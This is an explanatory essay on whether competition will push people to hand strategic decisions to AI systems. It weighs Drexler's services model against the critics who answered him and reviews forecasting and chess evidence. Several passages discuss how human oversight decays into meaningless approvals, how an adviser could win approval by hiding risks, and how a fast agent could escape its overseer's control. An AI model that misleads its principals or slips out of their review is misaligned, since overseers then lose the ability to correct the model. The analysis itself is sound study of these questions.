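# Will humans delegate strategic decisions to AI systems, and would competition force them to?

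## What it means to hand over a strategic decision

A strategic decision is a choice of goals, commitments or major resources that guides many later actions and is hard to reverse. Governments make such decisions when they join an alliance or go to war, companies when they buy a rival or build a factory, and AI laboratories when they decide what kind of system to train next. The people in charge have always relied on advisers, and some of their advice now comes from AI systems. It is still an open question whether they will let these systems make the decisions. By November 2026 the dispute over this had a name, "Handoverism". In *AI #196*, the commentator thezvi described critics who accuse Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, of planning to hand power over to AI, though he thought Anthropic had no plan.

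### One decision under five arrangements

Suppose a German maker of water pumps is considering whether to enter the Brazilian market. Entry would cost about €30 million, mostly for a plant that would be hard to resell, and would occupy the firm's best engineers for three years. An AI system could take part in this decision in at least five ways.

The AI system could supply facts, such as tariffs, competitors' prices and the state of Brazilian irrigation networks, and leave everything else to the directors. It could propose options: building a plant, contracting with a local distributor, buying a Brazilian firm, or staying out. It could recommend one of these and give reasons, but take no action until the directors vote. It could act unless stopped, announcing on Monday that it will sign the construction contract on Friday and then signing if no director objects. Or it could act alone, and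 the directors would learn about the plant from the next quarterly accounts.

An AI adviser proposes or ranks options while a person chooses. Delegation means letting an AI system's choice take effect without a person making that choice, so it begins when a system acts unless stopped. Suppose a system messages a firm's directors on Monday that it will commit €30 million to entering Brazil unless they object. They could say no, but they may be travelling or divided, or may not read the message. If the system had only recommended the plan, the firm would stay out of Brazil until the directors approved it. Because the system acts unless stopped, their failure to respond commits the firm to spending the money without any person having chosen to do so.

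Directors who hand a decision to an AI system may still have a role in it. A person reviews the system's proposal by examining it before it takes effect, and overrides it by rejecting or replacing it. The final say is the recognised right to approve, change or stop a decision, and directors can hold it for years without reviewing or overriding anything. A board may keep the final say even when the system acts alone, but using it after the system has signed a contract means paying to get out of that contract.

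Engineers drew up scales of this sort long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) A more recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five levels named after the role left to the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

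The approver level does not exactly match any one of the pump maker's arrangements. The agent recommends in cases someone has flagged in advance and acts alone in all others, so much depends on who chooses the flagged cases. "Consultant" also means different things in different papers. The scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses it for an AI system that waits for a person to call on it, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses it for a person whom an agent already at work asks for expertise and preferences.

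### Strategy and tactics

These two papers also seem to disagree about whether anyone has yet built a fully autonomous agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, at the observer level, while *Defining AI Agents* says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. They probably disagree partly because they are considering different decisions. The AI Scientist may carry out a study without help, but a person decided that it should do research and gave it the computing power.

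A tactical decision is a choice about how to act within an existing strategy, often under time pressure. For the pump maker, deciding what discount to offer a particular customer is tactical, while deciding to be in Brazil is strategic. The distinction matters in this debate, notably to the researcher Eric Drexler, who expects people to keep strategic decisions for themselves.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) helps explain its appeal. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It arranges goals in a hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones, and someone can lose control at a low level but keep it higher up. On this view, a board that lets a machine set discounts has given up fairly little control. However, the subsystems' goals must fit the higher-level goals well enough, and must also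 fit each other where the subsystems overlap.

When that condition fails, tactical choices can settle a strategic one. Suppose the pump maker's directors postpone the Brazilian question for a year. AI systems already handle sales, purchasing and hiring, and each may commit up to €50,000 at a time. The sales system answers enquiries from Brazil because the orders are profitable, and offers a discount to a distributor in São Paulo. The purchasing system rents warehouse space near the port of Santos because bulk shipping is cheaper. The hiring system takes on Portuguese-speaking support staff to handle complaints. Each commitment is within the limit and none looks like a decision to enter a market, but after sixty of them, averaging €40,000 each, the firm has put €2.4 million into Brazil and draws a tenth of its revenue from there. The directors can still vote to stay out, but that would now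 mean breaking leases, dismissing staff and abandoning customers.

Employees can cause the same drift, and firms have ways to prevent it. A cap on total commitments per country, rather than per contract, would have brought the matter to the board within months. But AI systems can make many more such choices in a week than a sales department does, so the directors would need to set the cap before the drift began.

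### Formal and effective authority

The pump maker's directors kept their formal authority (the right to decide) throughout that year, but they lost some of their effective authority (actual influence over the outcome).

An essay in E-International Relations (2022) on AI in the US military argues that a decision is the output of a process, rather than a single moment that belongs to either a person or a machine, so changing the process changes the decision. One example is a "decision point", a moment in an operation when planners expect the commander to make a key choice. Staff list the possible courses of action beforehand, with the events that should trigger each one. During the fighting, somebody has to judge from fast and sometimes deceptive reports whether those events have occurred. If an AI system makes that judgement, the commander still gives the order, but the system has helped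 to determine which order it is and when it comes. This argument is based on how doctrine describes command, and how much a given system influences a given commander would have to be measured.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A director with this bias would vote for the Brazilian plant because of the system's sales forecast, despite having a letter from a local distributor showing that the forecast had counted the same customers twice.

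Giving humans a larger formal role does not remove this problem. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even at Level 1 autonomy, near the bottom of the scale, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of the approver level. The order of the five arrangements is therefore a more reliable guide to formal authority than to effective authority. For example, directors who read every Monday notice and often object may have more influence than directors who approve each recommendation without reading it.

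A better test of whether directors are checking an AI system's recommendations than counting overrides is whether they catch the faulty ones, and whether they had any information that did not come from the system. The override count can't settle the question, because if directors reject 2 recommendations out of 200, the system may be very good or the directors may not be checking.

### Three claims in dispute

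The argument about handing over strategic decisions combines three claims: that AI systems will decide better than people, that people will keep the final say over value tradeoffs, and that competition will force holdouts to delegate. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The claim that AI decides better would gain support if AI systems got better results than people when given the same decisions and information, judged by a standard that both sides had accepted in advance. It would lose support if people did better, or if the systems did better only on work with checkable answers. Strategic decisions are hard to test this way because a firm makes few of them and waits years for the results. The firm also never learns how the alternative would have turned out, such as staying in its home market instead of entering Brazil.

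The November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives some early evidence on tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the gap may be closing, as Newsroom America also reported that METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

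Calling a decision "better" also assumes agreement on what the decision is for. Facts alone do not settle a value tradeoff, which is a choice of how much of one good to give up for another. If the pump maker can pay for Brazil only by closing a plant in its home town, the directors cannot learn from a forecast how many local jobs a given profit is worth. The claim that people keep these choices would hold up if people set the weight given to each good themselves, changed the weights when they disliked the results, and saw later decisions change accordingly. It would count against the claim if people approved AI-proposed weights that nobody had examined, or gave up the right to set the weights altogether.

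Weights of this kind can be hard to spot because some look like technical settings. Suppose the Brazilian plant would bring in a single profit of €100 million in twenty years. At a discount rate of 8% a year, that profit is worth about €21 million today, less than the €30 million cost, so the firm should stay out. At 4%, it is worth about €46 million, so the firm should go in. Interest rates narrow the range of reasonable discount rates, but they don't determine how much the owners should care about the distant future. An AI system that picks the discount rate therefore makes part of the value tradeoff, even if a person signs the contract.

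The third claim is competitive necessity, meaning that an actor that declines to delegate loses so much to rivals that it must delegate or drop out. Evidence for it would be holdouts that shrank, failed or gave in because they refused to delegate, and not because they had a worse product or too little money. Holdouts that prosper would count against it, as would rivals or regulators that agree on limits and keep to them. Firms that delegate need to be compared with firms that use AI only as an adviser, because if a firm gets most of the benefit from a recommendation that its directors then review, competition will push it to buy the adviser but not to give up the choice.

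Whether competition forces delegation therefore depends heavily on how long review takes compared with the rest of the process. If entering Brazil takes eighteen months and the directors need two weeks to review the proposal, a rival that skips review saves less than 3% of the time. If a price is available for only one second, any human review is too slow. Competitive necessity is harder to doubt when a rival makes fifty strategic moves a year, because a firm whose directors review every move can make only as many as they have time to consider. The rival could make somewhat worse choices than people would and still win by making more moves, so competition might force delegation even where AI systems don't make better decisions.

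### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI systems are strongest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR measures their ability by time horizon, the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, that a system is expected to complete half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best systems have a horizon of about one working week. That figure deserves caution because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice before its November update that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in January METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Results on companies' own work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that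 take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Naam puts the horizon for 80% success, rather than 50%, on internal tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, having adjusted the OpenAI figure upward.

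## Drexler's argument that humans will keep strategic decisions, and the replies

Eric Drexler assumes that AI systems will come to outperform people at nearly every task, including strategic planning, but he still expects senior leaders to make the strategic choices. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this model, advanced AI arrives as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit, so nobody needs to build a single agent with broad goals of its own. Strategic advice would be one more service, and section 27 argues that competition would give leaders little reason to hand over the decision as well.

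### The argument of section 27

Drexler accepts that competition can force people to delegate decisions to AI. He writes that it "will drive humans to implement AI-controlled decision processes" where AI systems outperform people on speed and quality taken together. He disputes only whether it will do so at the strategic level.

He thinks speed often decides the outcome in tactics. A computer can steer a vehicle or launch a defensive missile faster than a person can, and an army or trading firm that refuses to use one may lose. Strategic plans guide action over long periods, so a better plan is usually worth more than an earlier one. The German pump maker would lose far more by entering the wrong country than by entering the right one a week late.

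Drexler argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader can benefit from its abilities and still make the choice. Because human preferences are uncertain and may conflict, he suggests that the system compare options by Pareto criteria rather than a single score. It would drop an option if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, then show the leader the costs, benefits and risks of those that remain.

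People can do much of the deliberation about emergencies beforehand. A strategy that they revise over decades can include orders for immediate action if certain events occur, as American nuclear plans do. Drexler expects that few surprises will require an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed, especially if leaders have had superb advice until then. If one does, the leader could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". An approved strategy could also allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances.

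Finally, Drexler argues that leaders risk more and gain less as they hand over higher-level decisions, unless they are very confident that an AI system's choices will match human preferences. He expects them to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them.

The provisions for emergencies allow more delegation than the section acknowledges. An AI system that judges whether the triggering event has occurred shapes the decision, as it does at a commander's decision points, but here no person gives the order afterwards. If the system is also allowed great flexibility, it picks the response too, probably when the stakes are highest. This is delegation, even though a person approved it in advance. How much the leader has delegated depends on the wording of the order. An order to move the fleet to one of two named ports leaves the system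 far less to decide than an order to protect the fleet.

The step about quality also has a gap, because a person offered excellent options may not pick the best one. If the system would choose better among them, a leader who insists on choosing will make worse decisions, and the concession about speed and quality then applies to strategy as well. The argument works only if people choose about as well as the system would, or not so much worse that rivals could exploit the difference.

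### Whether a company would still need a human chief executive

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, criticised this gap in *Comments on CAIS*. He argued that once a chief executive cannot improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's implementation, "there's no reason to have that CEO any more". Firms would then merge their narrow systems into one that both decides and acts, and might give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. They differ mainly over how strongly firms would be pushed towards it.

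In most companies, though, the board can dismiss the chief executive. Drexler's own argument makes an exception for leaders whom more powerful people dislodge. An executive's wish to keep power therefore keeps a human in the role only if the board also wants a human there, and directors may care more about returns than about who runs the firm. The argument from self-interest is stronger for a head of state, or a founder with a majority of the votes, because nobody above them can easily replace them.

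Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, wrote a widely discussed summary of Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. It repeats the view that people could keep important strategic decisions while AI services handle the tactical tasks that need quick reactions. In an exchange with Ngo, Shah considered the objection that companies with AI chief executives would outcompete the rest, but he did not find it very important. He argued that an AI adviser would do most of the thinking and a person would only need to check that the plan made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services, so review need not slow decisions much.

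Ngo answered that a person in this position can only stop the AI, which otherwise acts on its own. He compared the AI to a chief executive today and the people to a board of directors. Shah replied that people have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with what they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal.

Shah and Ngo were partly describing different arrangements, because Shah's AI system makes recommendations while Ngo's acts unless someone stops it. Ngo could say that a reviewer who approves everything turns the first arrangement into the second, but he would have to show that for each company.

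The comparison with boards also partly supports each of them. A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, limits spending and votes on the largest commitments, but it gets most of its information from the person it oversees. Boards cope with this by hiring auditors, comparing the firm with its rivals and, if necessary, replacing the executive. It also helps that one executive can do only so much between meetings. An AI chief executive could do far more in that time, and if every available replacement came from the same developer, dismissing it might change little.

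Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, objected that someone in a hurry could take the strategic planner described in section 27, remove the part that makes its plans suitable for people, and have it write plans for machines to carry out directly. Shah thought that dangerous plans would be easier to notice and correct at this level, and that checking them might become standard practice, but he said he couldn't really explain why. Ngo had argued, relatedly, that a chief executive's work is almost all cognitive, so advising one well is nearly as hard as doing the job. Drexler infers that a system able to decide is also able to advise. If a system able to advise is also able to decide, a company that buys a first-rate adviser already has most of what it needs to replace its chief executive, and only its rules and habits keep the human in place.

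### Choosing from a menu that an AI system wrote

A leader who makes every choice may still have little control if an adviser steers those choices. Drexler addresses this in section 25 by distinguishing advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised for the result it would produce if the client accepted it. Developers who optimise for the result alone reward a system for getting its advice accepted, and therefore for exaggerating benefits and playing down risks.

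Suppose a plan for Brazil would earn the pump maker €10 million if the directors adopt it and nothing if they don't. If the system describes the plan honestly, there is a 40% chance they will adopt it, so its expected value is €4 million. If the system leaves out the currency risk, the chance rises to 90% and the expected value to €9 million. Training on results would therefore favour leaving the risk out. But if the developers score only what the plan would earn once adopted, both descriptions score €10 million, and hiding the risk doesn't raise the score. As Drexler puts it, the expected value of an outcome given an action does not depend on how probable the action is.

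This removes one incentive to mislead, but the forecasts could still be wrong. Drexler says that the system's competence would limit the quality of its assessments, and that the options must not meet the goal in harmful ways.

The method also does not settle which options reach the menu. Suppose plan A earns €10 million and closes the plant in the firm's home town, while plan B earns €8 million and keeps it open, with equal risk. If the system compares only profit and risk, the Pareto criteria remove B from the menu, but B stays if the system also counts local jobs. Directors who never saw B made no choice about the jobs, even if they chose freely among the plans they saw. As with the discount rate, whoever picks the measures makes part of the value tradeoff.

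Choosing from a menu gives directors control only under certain conditions. They have more control if they name the measures themselves, can ask for missing options, and can get a second menu from a system that another company built. One way to check is to give the same menu to two directors with opposed priorities. If both end up with nearly the same outcome, the menu largely determined the decision. Drexler's "quick, gut choice" gives a leader the least control, because thirty seconds is too short to ask what is missing.

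Drexler warns that if developers succeed by selling popular advice, their incentives will be perverse, because the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the most attention-grabbing news is often false. This qualifies section 27, because even if rivals never force a company to hand over its decisions, the market for advisers could push it towards systems that are good at winning its approval.

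### Lee's case from ordinary organisations

In 2025, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a conclusion close to Drexler's, but he started from how companies already work. His article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, responds to a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that organisations might have to cut back on human checks of AI decisions "or risk being outcompeted". Lee thinks organisations can keep the checks and still get most of the benefit of AI.

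Organisations usually take high-stakes decisions in three steps. Somebody writes a proposal, others review it, and then the organisation carries it out. AI could make the first step very fast, but physical work usually limits the speed of the last. If an AI system drew a blueprint for a factory in five minutes, the factory would still take months or years to build. Reviewing the blueprint would add little to the total time, as with the pump maker's entry into Brazil, and the factory might benefit for years.

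Lee adds that many banks and health care providers could already be much more productive with less oversight, but they keep it because a serious mistake would harm them more than the delay does. This is some of the better evidence because it concerns a pressure that exists now, though it rests on what software engineers tend to say about their employers, not on measurements. It also comes largely from regulated industries, where the law imposes similar checks on every competitor. That suggests rules can protect human review from competition, but it is less clear whether review would survive without them.

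Lee's experience with Claude Code, a system that writes and runs software, shows why review can fail. The system asked for permission before running risky commands, but he often didn't understand their purpose and soon gave blanket permission for many of them. He now favours limiting what an agent can reach and reviewing its finished work. This approach suits software, because a programmer can test a new version in isolation and delete it if it is bad. It suits a decision about a Brazilian plant less well, because a board can't try out the plant and then undo the decision.

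A reader of Understanding AI objected that people defer to experts all the time and would defer to an AI system that everybody called superhuman. Lee replied that some lawyers had filed AI-written briefs without checking them and got into trouble, and that the profession learned from this to check. His reply is persuasive for decisions whose errors are found quickly. An opposing lawyer may find an invented precedent within days, but strategic errors can stay hidden for years.

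His argument about context and values is harder to dismiss, because it does not assume that review takes little effort or that AI systems are weak. A chief executive who sees a blueprint may realise that she forgot to mention an important goal. A contractor may know something from a private conversation that nobody wrote down. Drexler calls human oversight in engineering design "a source of value", since finding out what people want is part of the job. AI systems may get more of this information by sitting in on meetings and reading correspondence. But people discover some preferences only when they see a concrete proposal, so a system would still have to ask them.

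### When review does more harm than good

Drexler, Shah and Lee all argue that human review need not cost much time. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows that review can be a bad bargain even if it takes no time at all. Review pays when

p·d·L > (1−p)·f·G + C

Here p is the chance that a proposal is bad, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad proposal, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. On the right side, f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good proposal, G is the gain lost by rejecting it, and C is the loss from delay. The left side is the average loss that review prevents per proposal, and the right side is the average loss that it causes.

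Suppose the reviewer catches half of the bad proposals (d = 0.5) and rejects 5% of the good ones (f = 0.05), a good proposal is worth 10 units (G = 10), and delay causes no loss.

| Chance of a bad proposal (p) | Loss avoided (L) | Saving from review | Cost of wrong rejections | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 25 | 0.50 | Yes |
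| 0.05% | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.50 | Yes |

With a loss of 100, review makes decisions worse on average once fewer than about 1% of proposals are bad. The reviewer is no worse than before, but she now has so few bad proposals to catch that she loses more by rejecting good ones than she saves by stopping bad ones. Faster review would not solve this, because the delay is already zero. A rival that drops review would gain by making better decisions on average, and Drexler's concession would favour the rival.

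The reviewer could make review worthwhile again by rejecting only proposals that she is confident are bad. If she then catches 30% of the bad ones but rejects only 1% of the good ones, at an error rate of 0.5% review saves 0.15 units by stopping bad proposals and loses 0.10 by rejecting good ones. She could also improve proposals, as Lee expects, instead of only accepting or rejecting them. If her private knowledge adds 10 units to one good proposal in twenty, that gain alone makes up for the good proposals she wrongly rejects. Studies in chess, forecasting and medicine offer some evidence of how often people manage either.

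A reviewer who approves everything has d and f both equal to zero, so she saves the company nothing and only delays its decisions. Competition therefore puts little pressure on a company to abolish her position, and much more on her to approve everything. A company could keep human approval of every strategic decision and still lose nearly all the control that approval was meant to provide.

A far larger loss changes the result, as the last two rows of the table show. The break-even error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the loss, so if a bad decision would cost 10,000 units, review is worthwhile unless fewer than about one proposal in 10,000 is bad. This favours Drexler, because strategic decisions often risk very large losses. But competition may remove review even where it is worth having. In the last row's case, if ten rivals each made 20 such decisions a year without review,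 each would have about a 90% chance of meeting no bad proposal in ten years. Around nine of the ten would then finish the decade ahead of a company that used review, and investors might well conclude that review was a waste.

In practice, nobody knows p for strategic decisions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of proposals are bad, a company would need about 300 in a row without a bad one, assuming that the error rate stays constant and that the company can recognise a bad proposal afterwards. At ten strategic decisions a year, this would take thirty years. Until then, the company has to average the values of p it thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose the directors believe there is an 80% chance that 0.1% of the system's proposals are bad, and a 20% chance that 6% are. The average is 1.28%, so with a loss of 100, review is still worthwhile even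 though the system is probably excellent. This supports Drexler's view that leaders should not cede control without high confidence in the system, but the support will weaken if AI systems build up long records on decisions similar enough to strategic ones.

### Rivals who do not wait

Lee's factory example favors his argument because nobody is trying to destroy the factory while its directors deliberate. A reader of Understanding AI proposed the example of a bodyguard instead. Nobody wants a bodyguard to wait for approval, especially if the enemy has told its own AI to attack without asking anyone. The same would apply to the police and the military.

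Lee accepted that combat is one of the harder cases, and expected armies to give automated systems some authority, with bad consequences. He thought a drone might decide when to fire at its assigned target, but found it harder to imagine an army automating the orders that drones receive, and harder still to imagine it automating decisions about how many drones to send to part of a battlefield. This resembles Drexler's division between tactics and strategy, though Lee calls some choices strategic that a general would probably call tactical. His reply also relies on how hard such automation is to imagine. If one side could redeploy its drones every minute and the other needed an hour to approve each redeployment, the slower side would come under pressure to automate those decisions too.

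Other writers doubt that the division would hold against very capable rivals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people whose competitors use superintelligence may have to deploy it themselves or lose. He also asks whether anyone could keep it restricted if everyone else let it act freely. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre asked his host to imagine controlling a version of him that ran a thousand times faster, physically and mentally. He thought this would be basically impossible if the fast version resisted, and quite hard even if it wanted to be a good employee. While the overseer spent one eight-hour day reading a proposal, the fast version could do about four years of full-time work.

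Aguirre's example assumes an agent that keeps acting while its overseer reads. Drexler's services do a bounded task and stop, so a planner could finish in a minute and then wait a week for an answer. The wait would be harmless unless a rival took advantage of it. Drexler therefore relies on defence in section 29, where he suggests that defenders could have very large advantages in resources for analysis, planning and intelligence, and could prepare against threats in advance, leaving people to make the strategic choices "at a human pace". Wei Dai asked when defenders would have time to prepare unopposed, since somebody could assemble a dangerous agent from the same services as soon as they existed. Shah thought Drexler would not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services themselves. Wei Dai doubted that this was Drexler's position, because Drexler's report discusses at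 length how to defend against such agents.

Drexler's 2026 synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, still leaves the choice to people and describes the organisation around it in more detail. Competing AI systems propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and clarify tradeoffs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and authority, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. The systems have opposed roles and varied training to prevent them from colluding. A critic may find an option that a proposer left out, which answers part of the worry about menus. This would help less if all the systems had learned the same blind spot.

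His treatment of rivals has changed more. In 2019 he argued mainly that strategic competition leaves time for human choice. In the synthesis, he argues that advanced AI could reduce the reasons to compete. If AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, getting a bigger share would matter less than making sure the expansion happens. The argument assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Suppose a state with half of today's resources can either accept half of the enlarged total or race for 90% of it and risk keeping only what it has now. Under logarithmic utility, it should refuse to race if the chance of failure is more than about 8%. Drexler adds that no state can be confident of winning, because too much about its rivals' systems will remain unknown.

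That calculation leaves out fear of the other side. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that abundance would not make anyone secure, so it also calls for effective defences and ways to verify that rivals are not preparing to strike. If states achieved these, a leader could safely wait for human review. If they failed, the only reply left to Mowshowitz's question would be the 2019 argument about the slower pace of strategy.

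The synthesis also makes a weaker claim than the report did. In 2019 Drexler expected senior leaders to keep their authority. In 2026 he says he is analysing options, not making predictions, so his account of people choosing among AI-written plans shows how they could keep strategic decisions but leaves open whether they will. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists several important questions he says little about, including what happens when people would want agents even though powerful services are available.

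## Chess, forecasting and medicine, where AI decisions can be scored

Drexler and Ngo both assume that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people. Strategic decisions offer little direct evidence for this, but psychologists, chess players and forecasters have long compared people with machines on problems with checkable answers. Some of these comparisons also show how often people improve a machine's choices by reviewing them.

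### Formulas against experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, such as predictions of which students would get good grades and which released prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all the studies.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, compared experts' informal judgments with "mechanical" predictions, made by a formula or fixed rule, across 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16%. The two were about equally accurate in the rest.

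Consistency explains part of the advantage of statistical methods over experts. A statistical method can be fully reproducible, whereas an expert may judge the same file differently on different days (Aegisdottir 2006). Kuncel (2013) adds that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision. This is a difficulty for Drexler's proposal that AI systems lay out the options and people choose among them. The research on formulas suggests that people should gather the facts and let the machine choose, at least when everybody agrees on what counts as a good result.

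Meehl described the main exception himself. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Lee's contractor, who knows something from a private conversation, is in the same position. However, experts also make exceptions for facts that matter much less than a broken leg. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, where one might expect human insight to help most.

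### Human and machine teams in chess

Chess has a longer record of what people can add to a machine that already plays better than they do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. A year later, in León, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before, but this match ended 3–3, apparently because the computers offset much of his advantage.

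In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines did better than the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers and were good at directing the engines to the positions that most needed analysis. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that a weak player with a good process could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a worse process.

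That advantage later shrank to little or nothing, but people disagree about when. The best-known series of freestyle tournaments ended in 2008. In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen still presented teams of humans and machines as stronger than engines alone. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten the engine Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws. No team of humans and machines played in that match, though many people take it as the end of the human contribution. The earlier tournaments are also imperfect evidence, because a winning team might have had better hardware or opening files than the engines it beat.

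Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use engines, but their results don't show when human help stopped improving engines' play. Top players now draw nearly all of their games, which could mean that people add nothing, or that engines are too strong for human contributions to change the result. In either case, people remained useful for some years after machines overtook them. Shah's human reviewer could therefore be valuable for a while even if the AI system is the better strategist, but there is little reason from chess to expect this to last.

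### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting is closer to strategy because it concerns wars, elections and prices. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, are the usual human standard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters.

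On ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, models estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Epoch AI notes that the models therefore cannot have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The others are "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about one-off events.

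ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). It converts this to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Before any adjustment for difficulty, a forecaster who is always 20 percentage points off would score 80.

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On market questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported a score of 80.3 for the superforecasters in April and 75.8 for the best AI system. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reported that by 11 August a system from the startup Cassi AI led by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters had forecast only once, in July 2024, and their score fell because ForecastBench rescaled it as harder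 questions entered the pool. Across both types of question, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between Cassi's accuracy and theirs (p = 0.41).

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do better when they discuss and revise them. It also suspected that some AI systems were mostly copying the market. ForecastBench shows entrants the price on each market question from ten days before the forecast is due, and Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted this price would score about 71. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price. Only Cassi and the superforecasters, who had also seen prices, came close to showing that they could beat it.

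This matters for strategy because there is no market price to consult on whether a water-pump plant in Brazil will make money. On market questions, the benchmark organisers' own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. These baselines are much simpler than Cassi's system, which searches for current information and combines several models, but the gap suggests that part of the AI systems' apparent skill comes from human traders.

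Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between professional forecasters and bots. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on 99 questions and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Significant win for professionals? |
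|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that each team gave to what happened, and zero would mean a tie. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The professionals have never lost a season, but their summer lead was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

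On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* lists typical questions, such as how much Brent crude would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants gained the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest. While the contest was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) counted AI systems in five of the top ten places, including first. A year earlier, one of Metaculus's own bots had finished 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

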